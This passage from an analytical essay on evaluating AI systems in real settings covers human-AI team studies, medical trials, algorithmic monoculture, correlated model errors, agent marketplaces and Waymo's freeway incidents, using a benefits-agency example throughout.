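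For choosing the software, however, the loss from removing it is a better measure than the Shapley value. C has the higher Shapley value, 502 against A's 475, although the office does better with A. Of C's 502, 480 (half of 960) comes from how the software would do with no caseworkers, and the agency doesn't plan to work that way. The loss from removal ranks the systems correctly because the office would fall back to the same 920 without either one.

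Under either method, the caseworkers' credit depends on which software they work with. Removing the same people, who appear in both columns, reduces the number of correct decisions by 70 with A and by 4 with C. A finance office that used C and saw reviewers correct so little might decide that it could do without them. An office that uses A would lose many more correct decisions if it did the same.

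The Shapley value takes a lot of computation in large scenarios. Five subjects form 32 possible groups, counting the empty one, and 20 subjects form more than a million. Removing each subject in turn takes only one extra run per subject, but researchers may not have done even that. In the river game, the mixed team collected more apples than any team made up of copies of a single model, except the all-Opus team. Opus probably deserves much of the credit, but Guo and colleagues never replaced it in the mixed team, so we don't know how many fewer apples the team would have collected without it.

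### Searching for revealing test cases

Most claims are easy, and both systems get them right. Testing goes faster if the evaluator can find the cases a stakeholder cares about. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to search for these cases when each test takes a lot of resources.

Their method models performance and preference separately. One statistical model predicts measured outcomes from the set-up of a test, and a second estimates how much a stakeholder likes those outcomes, based on answers to questions about which of two results is better. The method then prioritises tests that would improve either model or are predicted to produce results the stakeholder will rate highly.

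One application placed small generators on a power grid, with 20 possible sites and a power limit for each. The search produced different designs for a stakeholder who cared mainly about under-served areas and one who cared mainly about cost. In another application, a drone had to decide whether to spray fire retardant in a simulated town, and the search looked for layouts with a high risk of chemical damage and spreading fire. The method found test cases up to twice as good as those from the alternatives, by the researchers' own measure.

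GPT-4o, a language model, answered the questions in place of real stakeholders, following a written instruction such as to put priority areas first and cost second. The researchers scored the test cases with a formula they had written to match the instruction. The results show that the search can follow a stated preference efficiently, but not that the instruction describes what any real group wants.

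The method also assumes that the system under test doesn't change, that the stakeholder's preferences are stable and that the evaluator knows every relevant measure in advance. Parashar and colleagues leave settings with several agents to future work. The benefits agency could use such a search to collect difficult claims, perhaps overpayments for the finance office and wrongful denials for the claimants. It would still have to show those claims to reviewers.

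### Realism, cost and repeatability

Simulations are easy to repeat. Guo and colleagues could give every model the same maps and hidden rules. A test with real caseworkers couldn't be repeated this way, because they remember the claims they have already seen. But simulations with many agents can be expensive. Five agents playing five rounds of up to 400 steps, under three sets of rules, need up to 30,000 model calls for each model in each game. Smith and colleagues kept costs down by running every entry from 25 teams on one small model, Gemma 2, so the average score of 0.43 out of 1 is weak evidence of how larger models would perform.

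Repeatable tests can also become too familiar. Several participants in that contest reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the 14 that the organisers held back. New background players help prevent this, for the same reason that the agency keeps its old claims private.

The larger problem is that a simulation needs realistic behaviour from the other subjects. *AGI-Complete Evaluation* favours simulated societies because they will improve as AI agents do. This seems right for questions that no pilot could answer, such as what happens when every claimant has an assistant. A simulation is less helpful for the agency's immediate question. If the agency entered catch rates of 70% and 10%, the simulation would return 30 and 36 errors, and the agency would learn nothing new.

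A live trial would measure the catch rates, but it would have to be large. If each system handled a separate sample of 1,000 cases and the trial found 30 errors against 36, there would still be nearly a one-in-four chance that C's office is actually better. With 10,000 cases each and the same error rates, that chance would fall to about 1%, but the caseworkers would have to review 20,000 cases, and someone would have to find the errors they missed.

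As a cheaper compromise, the agency could run C on 10,000 old claims without any staff, collect the 400 or so errors, and mix them with correct decisions for the caseworkers to review. This would measure the catch rate to within about 3 percentage points. But errors shouldn't be much more common in the mixture than in real work, because people look harder when they find mistakes often.

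## Whether the best single subject makes the best scenario

The example of the agency's reviewers shows that a system that makes fewer errors on its own can leave the office with more errors, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that test at least two AI systems, both alone and with similar users, and check whether the system that does better alone also gets better results with users. Most studies test only one system, so they can show whether it helps people but not whether another would have helped them more.

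### People with one AI system

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. A standard deviation is how much individual results typically vary.

Two of the experiments came from one research team and used an AI of the same accuracy:

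| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 when people were stronger alone, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

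An organisation may still do better with a stronger AI, because the two figures have different baselines. People improved more on their own performance when the AI was the stronger one. If the agency's caseworkers get 92% of cases right, adding them to System A might produce a result above 92%, while adding them to System C might produce one slightly below C's 96%, so C's office could still be better.

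The pattern has continued with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers, and again found that people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. It also slightly overstates the shortfall, because the higher of two measured averages tends to be high partly by luck. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

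The update gives some support to choosing by solo performance, since people gained more from an AI that outperformed them. They also gained more when they and the AI handled different parts of a job. Both findings are correlations across very different experiments, so we can't tell from either what would happen if one office changed its software.

### Two models with the same kind of user

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran the more direct test in *ChatBench*. They recruited 650 people online to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine with a randomly assigned chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

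GPT-4o led Llama by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone. Its lead shrank to 9 points when users went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. Users sometimes left out information that the model needed, which reduced GPT-4o's advantage. They also noticed some of the models' mistakes, which helped Llama more because it made more of them.

So the better model stayed ahead on average, but a buyer who relied on the solo scores would have greatly overestimated its lead. That can change the buyer's decision even if the models' ranking stays the same. At the finance office's prices, C's six-point lead over A is worth 1 million a year. If working with caseworkers shrank that lead as much as in this experiment, it would be 1.2 to 2.2 points, worth 200,000 to 360,000 a year.

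The solo scores were even less useful for individual questions. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. If users had done as well as the model, the correlation would have been around 0.9.

The models' solo scores were much closer to users' scores when the test was more realistic. The average difference was 21 points when the models had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, and 10 points when they could answer freely. An evaluator who can't run a trial with users can at least test the AI in the form people will use.

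Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the data with a statistical model that accounts for question difficulty. Working alone, people got 55.5% of questions right. GPT-4o raised that by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the data don't clearly show that GPT-4o was the better partner. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve, so they were doing more than copying its answers.

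People are subjects too, and their ranking also changed. People's ability to answer questions with AI was related to their ability to answer them alone, but at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI was unrelated to ability alone. People who were better at working out what the AI knew got more from it, though they were no better at solving problems alone. An agency that chose its reviewers by testing them without the software might therefore miss some of those who would do best with it.

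Riedl and Weidmann found a different pattern in older experiments, where 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but couldn't talk to it. People gained only on questions the AI got right, and on every question it got wrong, they did worse than people without AI. This is probably the closer comparison for the benefits agency, because its caseworkers will see recommendations but won't converse with the software. The software's accuracy therefore matters more, but a persuasive error can also lead a caseworker to abandon the right answer.

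### Medical trials

A randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, with 1,298 members of the public, found the largest drop from models' performance alone to their performance with users. Participants read descriptions of medical problems and had to name a relevant condition and decide what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) reports that in this trial the models identified conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group.

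The models had the necessary knowledge, but it didn't reach the participants' answers, so people with a chatbot did worse than one would expect from the models' solo scores. *MedRoundsQA* found a related weakness when models had to question a simulated patient themselves. On 60 difficult cases, resident physicians got 48% right and the models 27%, and the physicians asked fewer questions.

Results with medically trained users are more encouraging. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through written cases. Those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students may know better than the public which facts to give a model and how to judge its reply, although the cases also differed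 from those in Bean's trial.

Training doesn't prevent people from trusting a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each received 16 dermatology questions, without a warning that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, but sometimes relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

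Unlike these studies, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured what happened to real patients. The trial included 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, to work with or without an AI that checked their notes. The AI was GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026).

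| Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | Odds 74% higher |
| Appropriate treatment plan | Odds 71% higher |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2%, against 2.0% without AI |
| Patient satisfaction | No difference |

The clinic's managers might reasonably call this a success, because the notes and treatment plans improved. Patients care more about getting better, and the trial found no significant difference there. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. With so few failures in either group, a clear benefit would be hard to detect even if the system were useful.

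Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. But the officers ignored the advice in 23% of those cases and followed it only partly in 57%. The experts considered the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases, a problem that a more accurate model would do little to solve.

Penda had reason to expect more. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that an internal audit of 100 cases with an earlier version found some improvements in care, which gave the clinic's quality team the confidence to continue. Such an audit is worth doing, but it can't replace counting the patients who recover.

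Changing the instructions given to a model can also change the result. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, gave 802 US adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Every version used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a ranking of models would not have distinguished between them. Some versions had detailed instructions to collect the patient's history, explain what to expect and suggest questions, while the control version had only brief instructions. With the detailed instructions, 73.8% of the patients who answered a survey felt prepared, compared with 57.0% in the control group.

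Clinicians who read the conversations also preferred the detailed version. But their ratings of individual conversations did not correlate significantly with the patients' ratings. A doctor may find a conversation thorough when the patient doesn't feel ready, or vice versa. The study was Google's own, and only 95 follow-up surveys came back after two weeks, so it provides little evidence about whether the appointments went better.

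It's still unclear whether newer models close the gap that Bean and colleagues found. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are far behind the leading models of December 2026. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six more recent models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, without users. It asked them how urgently patients in 60 written cases needed care. They gave an acceptable answer 78.7% of the time in free text and 84.4% when they had to pick a letter. But these cases already included the relevant facts, which Bean's participants had to supply themselves. A newer model might ask better questions, but only a new trial with members of the public could show how much that would help.

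### When every firm uses the best algorithm

The cases so far involve one person working with one AI. A different problem can occur when many organisations each choose the most accurate system and so end up using the same one. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that all of them can then do worse than if each had relied on its own less accurate judgement.

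In an invented example, two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest available candidate on its list. Each firm has a recruiter who lists the candidates in the correct order 80% of the time and otherwise moves the best one to the bottom. An algorithm makes the same mistake only 8% of the time, but it gives the same list to every firm that uses it. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

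| This firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its recruiter | 5.80 | 5.44 |
| The algorithm | 6.40 | 5.60 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 5.60 each, although they would have got 5.80 each if both had kept their recruiters.

Two firms miss the best candidate only when both their lists are wrong. If each uses its own recruiter, and each recruiter is independently wrong 20% of the time, both lists are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both use the same algorithm, both lists are wrong 8% of the time. The firms do best in total when one uses the algorithm and the other its recruiter, because both lists are then wrong only 1.6% of the time (0.08 × 0.2). But the firm with the recruiter does worse than its rival and would gain by switching to the algorithm.

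Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate lists disagree about the top candidate, the candidate at the top of either list is still worth more on average than the second one on that list.
- The firm that chooses second does better when the firm that chose first used a less accurate list.

For any level of human accuracy, there is then some more accurate algorithm that every firm will choose, even though all the firms would be better off if none of them used it.

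For sharing to be worse, the algorithm also has to be only moderately more accurate than the recruiters. In the example, an error rate below 4% would make sharing it better than using two recruiters. The pattern of errors also matters. Under Plackett–Luce, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, so every firm should use the most accurate list available. With some other patterns of error and 15 candidates, sharing a list can even be better than each firm using its own equally accurate one.

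The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with three candidates, the firms lost about 4% by sharing an algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later proved a limit on the loss for any number of firms. If every source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly, the firms' own choices produce at least half of the best possible total. They call this reassuring, though a loss of nearly half would still be serious. If the advice is systematically biased, the loss can be larger.

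These totals count only the value to the firms. A good candidate whom the algorithm ranks last loses both jobs, while one whom a single recruiter underrates still has a chance at the other firm. Similarly, if every benefits office bought System C and it assessed a particular kind of disability incorrectly, a claimant who moved to another town and applied again would get the same wrong result.

### Different models, similar mistakes

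Buying from different suppliers helps only if their systems make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on three datasets, the largest covering 349 models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and this was more common among accurate models. On one set of tests, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the two had no publicly known connection.

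Shared mistakes limit what a team of models can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Solo scores were a good guide here, because a buyer would have done better with the top model alone than with a vote among all 15. They would be less helpful for choosing a second system to check the first. Suppose the agency wants another AI to look for C's 40 errors per 1,000 cases. A very accurate checker that repeats 60% of those errors can catch at most 16 of them. A less accurate one that repeats only 20% could catch up to 32, although it would probably raise more false alarms. The agency should therefore test possible checkers on the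 cases C gets wrong, as well as comparing their overall accuracy.

### Markets of AI agents

Claude Opus 5.5 lost its lead in Guo and colleagues' orchard game when its teammates were other models. Markets add another complication because participants compete for business and can also influence how others choose.

In their 2025 paper *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which AI assistants shopped for customers and other AI agents represented businesses. The strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search tool gave them ideal options. Results got much worse as the market grew.

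All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received. This made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A restaurant with good food and a slow agent could therefore lose a customer to one with worse food and a faster agent.

Model quality mattered, since the strongest models could do nearly as well as possible under good conditions. But a customer couldn't avoid the bias by choosing a different model, because every model tested had it. A change to the market might work better, such as collecting offers for a fixed time and showing them all together. The experiment used simulated customers and businesses, so it doesn't show how much money real ones would lose, but it does give the operator of such a market something specific to test.

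### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless cars provide a test outside the laboratory because they already share the road with human drivers, pedestrians and police. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

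On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but continued to operate on city streets.

The crash figures and the ban are compatible, because they concern different outcomes.

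| Measure | What it captures | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per mile | Crashes in which someone is hurt, averaged over all driving | Passengers and other road users |
| Behaviour at closures | Whether cars respond properly to barriers and police | Road workers, police and regulators |

The crash rate already measures more than the car alone, since it also depends on how other drivers react to the car. It is good evidence that the cars reduce injuries under the conditions in which they have driven. But a car that enters a road closure without hitting anyone does not raise the crash rate, even if workers have to jump out of the way. An average over all miles can also hide a problem that occurs only on freeways.

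The closure shows how shared errors can matter on the road. A confused human driver usually puts only one car in the wrong place. Waymo's cars run similar software, so if one mishandles a situation, the next several to arrive may too. The company can also correct such a mistake across the whole fleet, which is impossible with human drivers.

Most of the evidence comes from roads where nearly all other drivers are human. If driverless cars became the majority, other drivers might behave differently around them, and a fault in one company's software could block far more traffic. The 82% figure may not hold under those conditions. For its decision about freeways, California would learn more from crash rates for freeway driving alone and a count of how often the cars fail to follow directions from police or road crews.
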